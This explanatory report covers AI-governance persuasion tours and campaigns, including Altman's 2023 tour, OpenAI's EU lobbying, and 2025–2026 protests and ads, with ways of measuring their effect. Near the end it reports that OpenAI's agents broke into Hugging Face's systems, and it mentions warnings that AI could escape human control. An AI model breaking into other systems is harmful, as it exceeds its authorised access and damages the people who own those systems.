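# Persuasion tours and advocacy campaigns for AI governance, and how their effects are measured

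## What is a persuasion tour, and how is it meant to change policy?

A persuasion tour is a series of meetings, talks or events in several places, run to win support for a policy position. Since 2023, company leaders, campaign groups and volunteers have used such tours to argue about AI governance (the laws, standards and agreements that steer how organisations build and use artificial intelligence). Some ask for testing or licensing of the largest AI models, while others ask governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all tasks. Most are counting on governments to act once enough of the right people have heard their case.

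### Four forms of campaign

On a company leader's tour of capitals, a chief executive meets heads of government and ministers, and usually gives a public talk and some interviews. Sam Altman's 2023 tour for OpenAI is the best-known case in AI. Such leaders get meetings that few campaigners could get, but the rules would bind their own businesses, so listeners have to judge their motives as well as their arguments. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes executives' warnings of catastrophe as a way to shift attention from present harms to possible future ones, and notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 kept to it.

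A briefing is a private meeting in which a campaigner explains an issue to a lawmaker or staff member and usually asks for something. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has built its work around briefings. In Britain, its staff meet parliamentarians one at a time and ask each to publicly support binding regulation, according to *How Effective Is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach*. A lawmaker who signs a campaign's statement is called a signatory. The conversion rate is the share of briefed lawmakers who then sign, counting only those who were not already supporters.

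Public talks and events are meant to reach people who vote, organise or write for newspapers. Humans in Control, an American grassroots group, trains volunteers to give presentations in their own towns and wants them to question presidential candidates about AI.

The last form is the mass campaign, which asks voters to contact their lawmakers. Any letter, email, call or visit from a voter to a lawmaker who represents their district counts as constituent contact. A mass campaign is not strictly a tour, since it need not involve travel, but touring groups often run one alongside their tours, and much of what they report as results comes from it.

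Political scientists sort these activities by audience. According to Lumen Learning's *Interest Groups Defined*, inside lobbying means taking an organisation's message directly to lawmakers, and outside lobbying means taking it to the public to reach lawmakers indirectly. Briefings are inside lobbying and talks and mass campaigns are outside lobbying, so a leader's tour tends to include both in one day.

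*Lobbying, inside and out* formally models a politician deciding how far a reform should go while one interest group pushes for change and another defends the status quo. Both groups use inside lobbying to shape the proposal's content and outside lobbying to affect whether it survives. Inside lobbying here includes contributions to decision-makers as well as information. In the model's equilibrium, spending on inside lobbying is associated with compromise, which is a sign that the group defending the status quo has influence. If AI policy works anything like this, a campaign that only holds private meetings is competing with company lobbyists through the method that suits them best.

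For *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman (1998) interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers in Washington. He gave more weight to leaders' need to demonstrate popular support on a particular issue than to an older explanation, that groups campaign publicly to recruit members. McKissick noted in a review of the book that Kollman's argument depends on distinguishing an issue's popularity from its salience, which is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. For example, nine in ten voters may favour a rule without caring enough about it to write a letter.

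### From a meeting to a law

A persuasion tour can change what AI companies do only if every step succeeds, from the first conversation to the work of a regulator.

| Step | What has to happen | How the chain can break |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A lawmaker or voter hears the case | The office ignores the email, or the hall fills with people who already agree |
| Belief | The listener comes to think that the risk is real and the proposed rule would reduce it | The listener accepts the risk and doubts the remedy |
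| Salience | The issue climbs the listener's list of concerns | Prices, health care or a war take its place |
| Public position | The lawmaker signs, speaks or pledges | Agreement stays private |
| Legislative action | Someone drafts a bill or amendment, calls a hearing, gathers votes | The signatory does nothing more, or has no power over the timetable |
| Law | The legislature passes the text and it takes effect | The bill loses, meets a veto, or passes with its main duties removed |
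| Enforcement | An agency gets staff, money and powers, and uses them | Companies comply on paper and nobody inspects |

A briefing affects a lawmaker's exposure to the issue and beliefs about it, then skips ahead to public position, because the campaigner asks for a signature before leaving the room. It does much less for salience, because the lawmaker returns to a full schedule, where priorities depend largely on party, press and voters. Constituent contact raises salience. From two hundred emails, a lawmaker learns little about machine learning but sees that some voters in the district care enough to write. Talks and events change exposure and belief among the public, and affect a legislature only if audience members then act. A leader's tour can skip several steps, because the ministers and heads of government it reaches can start legislation themselves. It can also influence the wording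 of a law, which a company leader may well want to weaken.

None of the four acts directly on enforcement. The chain also does not always run in order. A lawmaker can vote with the party without having any particular belief about AI, and an accident can raise salience overnight without any campaigning. The chain is best read as the campaigners' theory and as a list of places to look for evidence.

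Sceptics press hardest on the gap between public positions and legislative action. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, by the originator of ControlAI's plan, sets out a shorter chain from attention to information to persuasion to action, and calls persuasion the easiest step because people already care about staying alive. A reader replied that attention and information might be enough to get a vague statement signed, but that lawmakers would have to accept the underlying worldview before passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. The plan's originator answered that the aim was a sequence of publicly verifiable political acts, each harder and more important than the last. That design is reasonable, but willingness to take the easiest step is weak evidence of willingness to take the harder ones, so the objection stands until the harder acts happen.

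### Where is the bottleneck?

Campaigners on AI risk mostly see lack of awareness as the first obstacle to changing policy. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps: design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and convince them to take a stance. The second step makes sense only if those people do not already know about the danger. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder and chief executive, describes an "awareness gap" among decision-makers and the public, and said in an online discussion of the group's plans that "the bottleneck right now is lack of awareness". Miotti (2026) also argues that countries will not make the real sacrifices an international agreement requires unless they are deeply convinced of the danger. The plan is then to build a coalition of informed governments,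 followed by national prohibitions and treaties modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and then inspections and sanctions.

*The Bottleneck Is Political Will, Not Research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the risk. That is one advocate's guess, but if it is roughly right, the first briefing an office receives may have more effect than the tenth.

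A lack of political will is a broader problem than a lack of awareness, because a minister can understand a risk fully and still see no reward in acting on it. Humans in Control considers political will the main gap and grassroots organising one way to close it, but says that grassroots pressure alone would not produce the international agreement it wants. Others would have to provide the policy drafting, verification work, diplomacy and political leadership.

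The opposing view is that more persuasion would achieve little because so many people already agree. *Extinction Risk Is Not the Right First Sentence* reports that 89% of Britons favour an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

One version of this view is that the public worries about AI but gives it low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. About 60% of the public said in various polls that they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share held steady through nearly three years of open letters, summits and warnings from famous scientists.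 Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues argue from earlier political science that elites and institutions settle policy on low-salience issues, whatever the polls show. They still recommend a public campaign, but one about jobs and children. The survey fieldwork dates from June 2025, and attention to AI may have changed considerably since.

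The polls and the awareness gap can both be real because they mostly concern different people. A voter can want "rules for AI" without having heard of superintelligence, and a campaigner can't infer what a committee chair knows from a large majority among voters.

Others see opposition as the obstacle. *The Current AI Strategic Landscape* contrasts public support for regulation with governments and corporations that increasingly favour acceleration. Miotti acknowledges the scale of this opposition, citing reports that Washington lobbyists took in nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 and that a super PAC opposed to AI regulation had raised more than $125 million. (A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) He argues that companies will spend this money whether or not campaigns grow,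 so campaigners may as well expand their work. This addresses the worry about provoking the industry, but it does not show that informed lawmakers will hold their position once the money is spent in their districts.

Some argue that campaigners should not seek salience. Leicht claims in *Seductive Salience* that once an aspect of AI becomes a leading political issue, policy on it follows the general mood about the economy or big technology companies rather than the merits. He thinks public anger can block a bill, because people who agree on nothing else can agree to oppose it, but is a poor way to write technical rules, where a nearly right version may do harm. He would therefore keep frontier safety rules and treaties out of public attention and settle them through compromise. He accepts that some measures, such as large-scale redistribution after job losses, will never pass without public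 pressure, and that advocates have good reason to raise the salience if companies refuse every compromise. An older essay, *My Thoughts on the Social Response to AI Risk*, similarly favors work on the quality of regulation over broad public advocacy, because it expects substantial regulation to come by default. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggests drafting blueprints now so that they are ready when an incident makes politicians want them.

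If lawmakers have failed to act mainly because they are unaware of the issue, briefings alone should lead to bills. If the main obstacle is that the issue is a low priority or faces opposition, briefings should win many signatures from sympathetic lawmakers but little further action.

### Counting what a campaign achieved

Campaigns report several kinds of results, some closer to policy change than others. Outputs are what the campaign itself does, such as holding meetings, giving talks and sending emails through its website. Intermediate outcomes are what other people do in response that might lead to policy, such as signing statements, making speeches and holding parliamentary debates. Policy outcomes are laws, budgets and enforcement. Under the heading "Our Results Last Year", Miotti lists supportive lawmakers, debates, press articles, videos and messages from constituents. These are all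 outputs or intermediate outcomes rather than changes in the law, which is normal for a young campaign.

Even a genuine outcome might have happened without the campaign. A campaign's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. In a hypothetical case, a group briefs 100 lawmakers who have not signed its statement, and 40 then sign. Ten of the 40 would have signed anyway, because they had worried about AI for years or because a colleague was about to ask them. The conversion rate is 40%, but the effect is 40 − 10 = 30 signatures.

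Those 30 affect whether a bill passes only if the vote is close enough for 30 changed minds to change the result, and only if the people who signed the statement also vote for the bill. They make no difference to a bill that would have passed by 60 votes without them, or failed by 200.

The number 10 was given in the invented case, but nobody can observe it in real life, and the usual shortcuts mislead. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably friendlier to the cause than those who decline. Outside lobbying, in which groups appeal to the public, has a similar problem. Kollman's thesis *Outside lobbying*, which covers more than 60 interest groups, found that groups whose positions already agreed with public opinion tended to lobby this way more extensively. A group that mobilises voters and then wins may therefore have been likely to win anyway.

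Randomisation avoids this problem. Suppose the group randomly picks 100 of 200 lawmakers to invite to a briefing and doesn't invite the other 100 during the study. Friendly, hostile and indifferent lawmakers will be spread about evenly across both halves, so the uninvited half shows roughly what the invited half would have done without an invitation. Researchers call this a field experiment, because it takes place in a real setting and chance decides who is contacted.

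In practice, though, some lawmakers decline invitations. Suppose that 50 of the 100 invited lawmakers accept, and that 25 of those 50 sign, as do 3 of the 50 who declined. In the group without invitations, 10 of 100 sign. The intent-to-treat effect compares the two groups as the coin assigned them, whether or not a meeting took place. Here it is 28% minus 10%, or 18 percentage points, with a margin of about 11 points either way from chance alone in groups of this size. Comparing the 50% who signed after a briefing with the 6% who signed after declining one would give a gain of 44 points, but most of the lawmakers inclined to sign had accepted the meeting, so that comparison reintroduces the earlier problem.

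The 18-point difference is the effect of sending invitations. To estimate the effect of a meeting on a lawmaker who attends, an evaluator divides that by one half, the share of invited lawmakers who came, and gets 36 points. This assumes that an invitation without a meeting changes nobody's mind. If a lawmaker who attended a briefing persuades a colleague in the comparison group to sign, that group's figure rises above 10 and the subtraction understates the campaign's effect.

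## What did Sam Altman's 2023 world tour achieve?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent four weeks of May and June 2023 travelling between capitals and university towns, about six months after his company released ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) gives the trip's aim as hearing what users, developers, policymakers and the public wanted from AI. Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says 'optimistic' on global AI coordination* (2023) describes the trip as an attempt to capitalise on interest in AI and influence its regulation. Altman called it a "diplomatic mission" on stage in Seoul, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman is AI's compelling preacher* (2023).

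Altman's day in London was fairly typical of the tour. Fortune (2023) reported that he spoke at University College London, where admirers mobbed him for selfies and start-up advice, and then left to meet the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In New Delhi, Phartiyal (2023) reported, he told a newspaper's conference that "some nationally funded AI effort" seemed a good idea for India. Quartz lists meetings with Narendra Modi of India, Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, Emmanuel Macron of France and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

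Published counts of the stops differ. OpenAI's figures of 25 cities, 22 countries and six continents are more reliable than the others because the company knew its own itinerary. ETCentric's *OpenAI's Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023) listed the 17 cities planned in April, before OpenAI added more stops. Curto News' *Creator of ChatGPT travels the world to defend AI* counted 16 cities on five continents while Altman was still travelling. Business Insider's figure of 16 countries in three months is harder to explain, since it was published after the tour ended and covers a longer period, which would include Altman's April meeting with Japan's prime minister.

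Other executives were making similar visits. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, met EU regulators in Brussels in May. There he and Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, agreed to work on an "AI Pact", a set of voluntary commitments that companies would keep until the AI Act became binding.

The AI Act was still a draft at that point. *What does the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Actually Say?* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) explains that the Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, bans some uses and requires safeguards for high-risk ones. Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of it and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. Within days, by 26 May, he had withdrawn the warning and said that the company had no plans to leave.

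### What OpenAI had asked for in private

On 20 June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described in TIME what OpenAI had privately told EU officials, using European Commission records that Perrigo obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the EU's AI law would class general-purpose AI systems, which can do many different tasks, as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees never explained what good regulation would look like.

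Three months later, in September 2022, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper with proposed wording to the Commission and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. The paper, which TIME published in full, contains four main requests.

OpenAI's longest comment concerned general-purpose systems. A Council draft of the EU AI Act exempted providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that a company could then keep its exemption by not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting providers that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

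OpenAI also opposed an amendment in Parliament that would have classed a system as high-risk if it produced text that could pass for a human's. It preferred to rely on the draft's labelling rules. It asked that safety updates not trigger a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements. It also wanted the education and employment categories to cover only systems with a material effect on someone's opportunities, which would exclude systems that draft job advertisements or exam questions for a person to edit.

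| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, 14 June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from high-risk duties if the provider guards against misuse | No blanket high-risk label, but a new category of "foundation models" with a shorter list of duties | No blanket high-risk label, but duties for general-purpose models and extra ones for the most capable |
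| Drop the high-risk label for human-like generated text | Label absent | Label absent; separate rules on disclosing AI-generated content |
| Exempt safety updates from a new assessment | No matching change in TIME's account | No general exemption, though changes planned at the first assessment can escape a second |
| Narrow the education and employment categories | An exemption close to the request | An exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision |

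Parliament's version was a negotiating position for later talks with the member states' governments, although Perrigo calls it the final text. On generated text, Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told him, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, said the exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

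The result was more mixed for general-purpose models. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label, but Parliament gave providers new duties to prevent illegal output, disclose the use of copyrighted training material and assess risks. A spokesperson told TIME that the company supported the new category. The final Act kept and extended this approach. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes obligations for general-purpose models and a narrower class with high-impact capabilities. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI* confirms that general-purpose models are not high-risk under the Act, and lists duties such as cybersecurity, incident reporting and a copyright policy. OpenAI now publishes summaries of its training content because the Act requires them, a duty the company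 had not suggested in 2022.

### Did the tour change the Act?

The tour came too late to have had much influence on Parliament's text. OpenAI made its requests eight months before Altman set off. Parliament's two lead committees adopted their version, which covered foundation models, on 11 May 2023, before he reached Europe, and the full chamber approved it five weeks later. His threat to leave is also unlikely to have changed the text, since he withdrew it before the vote and Parliament kept the duties that applied to his company. The tour might still have influenced the later negotiations with governments. TIME's records don't show whether it did, because the last meeting Perrigo describes, OpenAI's demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission, took place on 31 March 2023.

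OpenAI's earlier private lobbying fits the dates much better, but legislators would have heard its main argument from larger companies and the American government even if OpenAI had sent nothing. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the heaviest duties on businesses that apply AI to a risky use, and to spare those that build the general-purpose system. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, published by a coalition of trade associations in September 2022, responded to the Council's plan to bring such systems under the law. A month later the American government warned the EU that risk-management duties for all providers of these systems would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

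EU legislators also had their own reasons to rewrite the draft. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces the Commission's approach to a white paper of February 2020, in which the Commission judged risk by sector and intended use. That approach did not fit systems with no single intended use. ChatGPT's popularity then took legislators by surprise, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). OpenAI probably changed the Act more by releasing ChatGPT than by anything Altman said on tour.

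Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for evidence that each rival explanation predicts. Here it would require the successive drafts and the correspondence behind them. The education and employment exemption is probably the best place to start, because legislators added it after OpenAI raised the concern and its purpose closely matches the company's request. But any firm selling writing tools to schools or employers had the same interest, and we can't infer who persuaded whom from the similarity between the request and the exemption.

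Britain's AI safety summit is a better candidate for a result of the tour. Sunak met Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and two weeks later he announced that Britain would host the summit. The timing is consistent with the tour having had an effect, but Sunak's government had already set up a taskforce on foundation models in April. Because two other companies were also at the meeting, it is hard to give Altman's tour more than a share of the credit.

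### Educating governments, or shaping the rules?

A Quartz article offered two interpretations of the tour, that national leaders needed someone to educate them about AI and that Altman was determined to shape regulation before it affected him.

The tour may have taught policymakers something about large AI models, though nobody measured what they knew before and after. OpenAI's team met dozens of senior policymakers and heads of state at a time when few governments had much experience of such models. The company reported that leaders wanted guardrails, continuing dialogue with the leading AI companies and safety commitments from them, and that they were open to exploring a global framework for powerful future systems. That summary is convenient for OpenAI, since it gives AI companies a permanent place in the discussion. The tour was also partly a sales trip. OpenAI's list of follow-up work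 starts with its products, including better performance in languages other than English and accessible prices for developers.

Critics prefer the second reading and accuse the company of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules meant to restrain it. On 16 May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Leufer contrasted such appeals for regulation with the 2022 paper, which he summed up as "trust us to self-regulate". He said OpenAI refused to let legislators turn its own safety practices into a legal minimum. Chander thought the company was using talk of public benefit to hide a financial interest.

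OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for the paper, that it had commented on the draft as it then stood, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. That defence has some force, because a company can sincerely want licences for the most powerful systems and lighter rules for the products it already sells. OpenAI also makes a good point about penalising providers that look for misuse. Leufer is slightly unfair to the paper, because OpenAI did propose writing assessment and mitigation into the law. But it proposed them in exchange for avoiding much heavier duties, and by its own account it was already doing both, so it would have had to change little.

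The difference between the public and private messages is harder to defend. Altman called for global regulation in front of sold-out audiences. He did criticise the Act openly in London, but OpenAI's detailed requests stayed private until TIME obtained them. The paper therefore supports the charge that OpenAI tried to weaken rules that would apply to it, but not the other common capture charge, that it wanted strict licensing to keep smaller rivals out.

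### The Security Council briefing of 2026

In Tokyo on 12 June 2023, as the tour was ending, Altman said he had begun it sceptical about global cooperation on existential risk in the short term but was now "quite optimistic", Reuters reported. Three years later, on 23 September 2026, he briefed the UN Security Council alongside Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, though the Council had discussed AI more broadly in 2023 and 2024.

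This time the executives made requests whose adoption can be checked. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for fast incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposals included common global standards for testing models and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

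The American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected new global governance structures at the same meeting. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The two countries reached a narrow deal on AI incidents around that time, which sounds similar to one of Altman's requests. But Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* shows that they were already discussing a notification system before the briefing, so the deal can't be attributed to the briefing alone.

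In a Council debate in late November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) covers the debate but mentions no decision. Guterres's wording is close to the executives', but he had pushed for global governance of AI long before they spoke. The same month, a General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Russia sponsored it, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), and its main themes were access for developing countries and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising the technology.

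## What public campaigns on AI risk have been run since 2025?

Since 2025, campaign groups have taken their case to voters by publishing a book, buying advertising, marching past company offices and training volunteers to speak in public libraries. Some want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, some want a freeze on all new AI development, and others ask only for "common-sense" rules. Most of these campaigns have taken place in the United States, with London the main exception.

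### A book, a pledge and some small marches

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The book's website has a page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where readers can pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence.

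The pledge commits people to march only if 100,000 sign up, because the organisers think a large march can be powerful but a small one can send the wrong message. If they never reach that number, they will put their effort into other strategies. By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the threshold, and 1,896 had signed up for updates.

The book may have achieved more through one reader, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits it with persuading Casar, who has since worked with Senator Bernie Sanders on a bill to ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz shares many of the book's fears, so his account is a sympathetic one, but he names a lawmaker and something that lawmaker went on to do. A documentary, *The AI Doc* (2026), also brought AI risk to a general audience.

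Street protests started very small and have grown. In late February 2026, PauseAI, an international group that wants a pause in frontier AI development, marched through London with Pull the Plug, a newer group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives an estimate of 300 people at the march's peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

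In March, Stop the AI Race marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to ask them to commit to a pause. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports nearly 200 protesters and an organiser's claim that this was the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Protesters returned to Anthropic's offices in November 2026, after the company went public. Some carried signs against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more intelligent without human help (Africanews, 2026).

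PauseAI US, which is independent of PauseAI, planned a conference in Washington for 11–14 April 2026. Volunteers would attend workshops on political change, lobby their own representatives and senators for the group's policy proposals, and demonstrate outside the Capitol. The announcement gives no target for attendance or the number of meetings.

### Advertisements, a coalition and YouTube

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has greatly increased its spending on reaching the public. On 9 February 2026 it launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, which called for state and federal AI safety rules. FLI could spend up to $8 million on the campaign, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*).

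The advertisements are about family and work. Combs (2026), in *Protect what's human*, describes one about whether children will still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. Its message is that machines cannot raise children. Another is a tribute to the workers who built America and ends with a call to regulate AI. The campaign's endorsers include Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She sued Character.ai and Google over his death. None of the lines Combs quotes mentions extinction, although a few months earlier FLI had gathered signatures from hundreds of famous people for a petition to prohibit superintelligence.

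In March 2026 FLI and other groups issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. On 15 September that year, FLI gathered a similar mix of people in Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly, a day of speeches. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported an audience of nearly 300.

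Sanders, who had been warning the public about AI for months, told the audience that AI could escape human control. He announced the bill with Casar and said he hoped the American and Chinese presidents would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke next. He wanted to restrict any exchange of chips and knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. Both men want curbs on AI companies, but a joint pause needs Chinese cooperation, which Bannon's plan would make harder to get.

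CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reports that another speaker, the conservative Texan congressman Chip Roy, described voters' worries about data centres' water use and noise. He said their deeper fear was what AI would mean for their children and communities.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy, campaigned through people who already had an audience. On 3 October 2026, a group of online video creators launched Team Human with its support. The creators published videos and asked their followers to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. The center said it would deliver the signatures to legislators. Around the same time, it ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and co-hosted an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators and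 media executives.

### Many places on one day

Three campaigns in the autumn of 2026 held similar events in many places at once, which needs more organisers and much less travel than a tour by one speaker. None of the campaigns described here sent one speaker from city to city, as Altman's tour did.

The National Walkout to Freeze AI took place on 20 October. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, National Nurses United and Humans in Control. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported that day that organisers expected more than 50 locations to take part. The organisers wanted a pause on new AI development until the public had more say in how AI is used, a share in its economic benefits and stronger safety protections.

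In November, parents' groups held rallies in seven American cities against Google's AI tools in schools. Days later, on 14 November, Humans in Control held its "AI Reality Check", for which volunteers around the country were to give a presentation on AI risks in their own towns. The one at the public library in Issaquah, Washington, was advertised as a free talk in plain language about jobs, children and the future, with no expertise required.

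### What the figures can show

| Campaign | Organiser | Date | Main demand | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March pledge | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Running by early 2026 | Treaty banning superintelligence | 1,056 by 31 May 2026 | Pledges |
| Protect What's Human | FLI | From 9 February 2026 | State and federal AI rules | Up to $8 million | Planned spending |
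| London march | PauseAI, Pull the Plug | Late February 2026 | Slow down | 300 at peak; 500 over the day | Attendance |
| San Francisco march | Stop the AI Race | March 2026 | Company commitments to pause | Nearly 200 | Attendance |
| Lobbying conference | PauseAI US | 11–14 April 2026 | The group's policy proposals | All of each participant's congressional offices | Planned meetings |
| Pro-Human Assembly | FLI | 15 September 2026 | Curbs on AI; speakers differed on which | Nearly 300 | Attendance |
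| Team Human | Video creators, Center for AI Safety | From 3 October 2026 | Global slowdown by agreement | More than 300 million | Combined subscribers |
| National Walkout | Irreplaceable and partners | 20 October 2026 | Freeze on AI development | More than 50 | Expected locations |
| AI Reality Check | Humans in Control | 14 November 2026 | "Commonsense AI rules" | No national total announced beforehand | Volunteers who stay |

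Team Human's 300 million is the largest number in the table but the least useful for measuring persuasion. It is the sum of the creators' subscriber totals, so it counts anyone who follows five of the channels five times. For example, if three channels have 10 million subscribers each, and 4 million people follow all three while everyone else follows just one, the combined total is 30 million, but the number of different people is 4 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 22 million.

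Most of those subscribers will not see any given video. If one in twenty watches the appeal and one viewer in a hundred signs, the campaign gets 1.1 million viewers and 11,000 signatures. These rates are invented, but any realistic ones would also shrink the total. Some signers will already have wanted a slowdown. A subscriber total is the most people a campaign might reach, which is useful when choosing creators to work with, but it doesn't measure how many people watched or changed their minds. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, published five days after the launch, gives the subscriber total but not the number of signatures. Cinema audience size would be a better measure of attention, since people who buy a ticket usually watch the whole film.

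Spending shows how seriously a campaign takes a place, but little else. FLI's $8 million is a maximum, and Hardin describes the initial investment in each state only as "six to seven figure". That could mean anything from $100,000 to nearly $10 million, so the first round might have cost half a million dollars or the entire budget. Even an exact figure would not show who saw the advertisements. FLI also chose states where large majorities already supported regulation and where, in several cases, legislators were already considering AI bills, so if one of those states passes a law, the advertising may have had little to do with it.

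Pledges measure willingness to act under certain conditions. The 100,000 threshold removes a good reason for not signing, the fear of turning up to a march with two hundred other people. It also means that signing takes little commitment, since nobody expects to reach 100,000 soon. The total of 1,056 is therefore discouraging, even if many sympathetic people never saw the page. The number who would march if a date were set could be higher or lower.

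Attending an event takes an afternoon, so attendance is better evidence of commitment, but it is easy to count in misleading ways. Of the two London figures, the first is the size of the crowd at one moment and the second is the total number of people who came at any point. Crowds of the same size can also differ in influence. The London march and the Pro-Human Assembly each drew about 300 people, but the Assembly put members of Congress from both parties on one stage, while the march showed that two groups of activists who often disagree could organise together. The number of locations is weaker evidence than either kind of attendance count, because a location may have five people or five hundred.

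Meetings matter more for legislation, but their number is easy to inflate. Each voter in a US state has one representative and two senators, so 100 volunteers who visit all their offices could report 300 meetings, even if they all live in one district and have reached only three offices. A meeting with a senator also counts the same as a chat with a junior aide. Soares gave *New York* magazine's Intelligencer a more informative account, which Mowshowitz quotes, of a meeting planned with one representative in September 2026. Soares said others stopped in until about six had come through, asking how much time was left.

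Those six came in the weeks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Two months before that, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian article that draws on Guardian reporting, says that new volunteers for PauseAI doubled after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The increase shows that frightening news recruits people, but not that PauseAI's campaigning caused the alarm, although PauseAI did give alarmed people a group to join.

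David Sacks, an ally of Trump on AI policy, complained of an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public, according to the *Los Angeles Times* column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026). Some of the campaigning was certainly orchestrated, since FLI had bought advertising and organised an assembly. But PauseAI's volunteer numbers rose most steeply after a real security breach and a resignation, events that could alarm people without advertising.

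### Why Humans in Control counts the volunteers who stay

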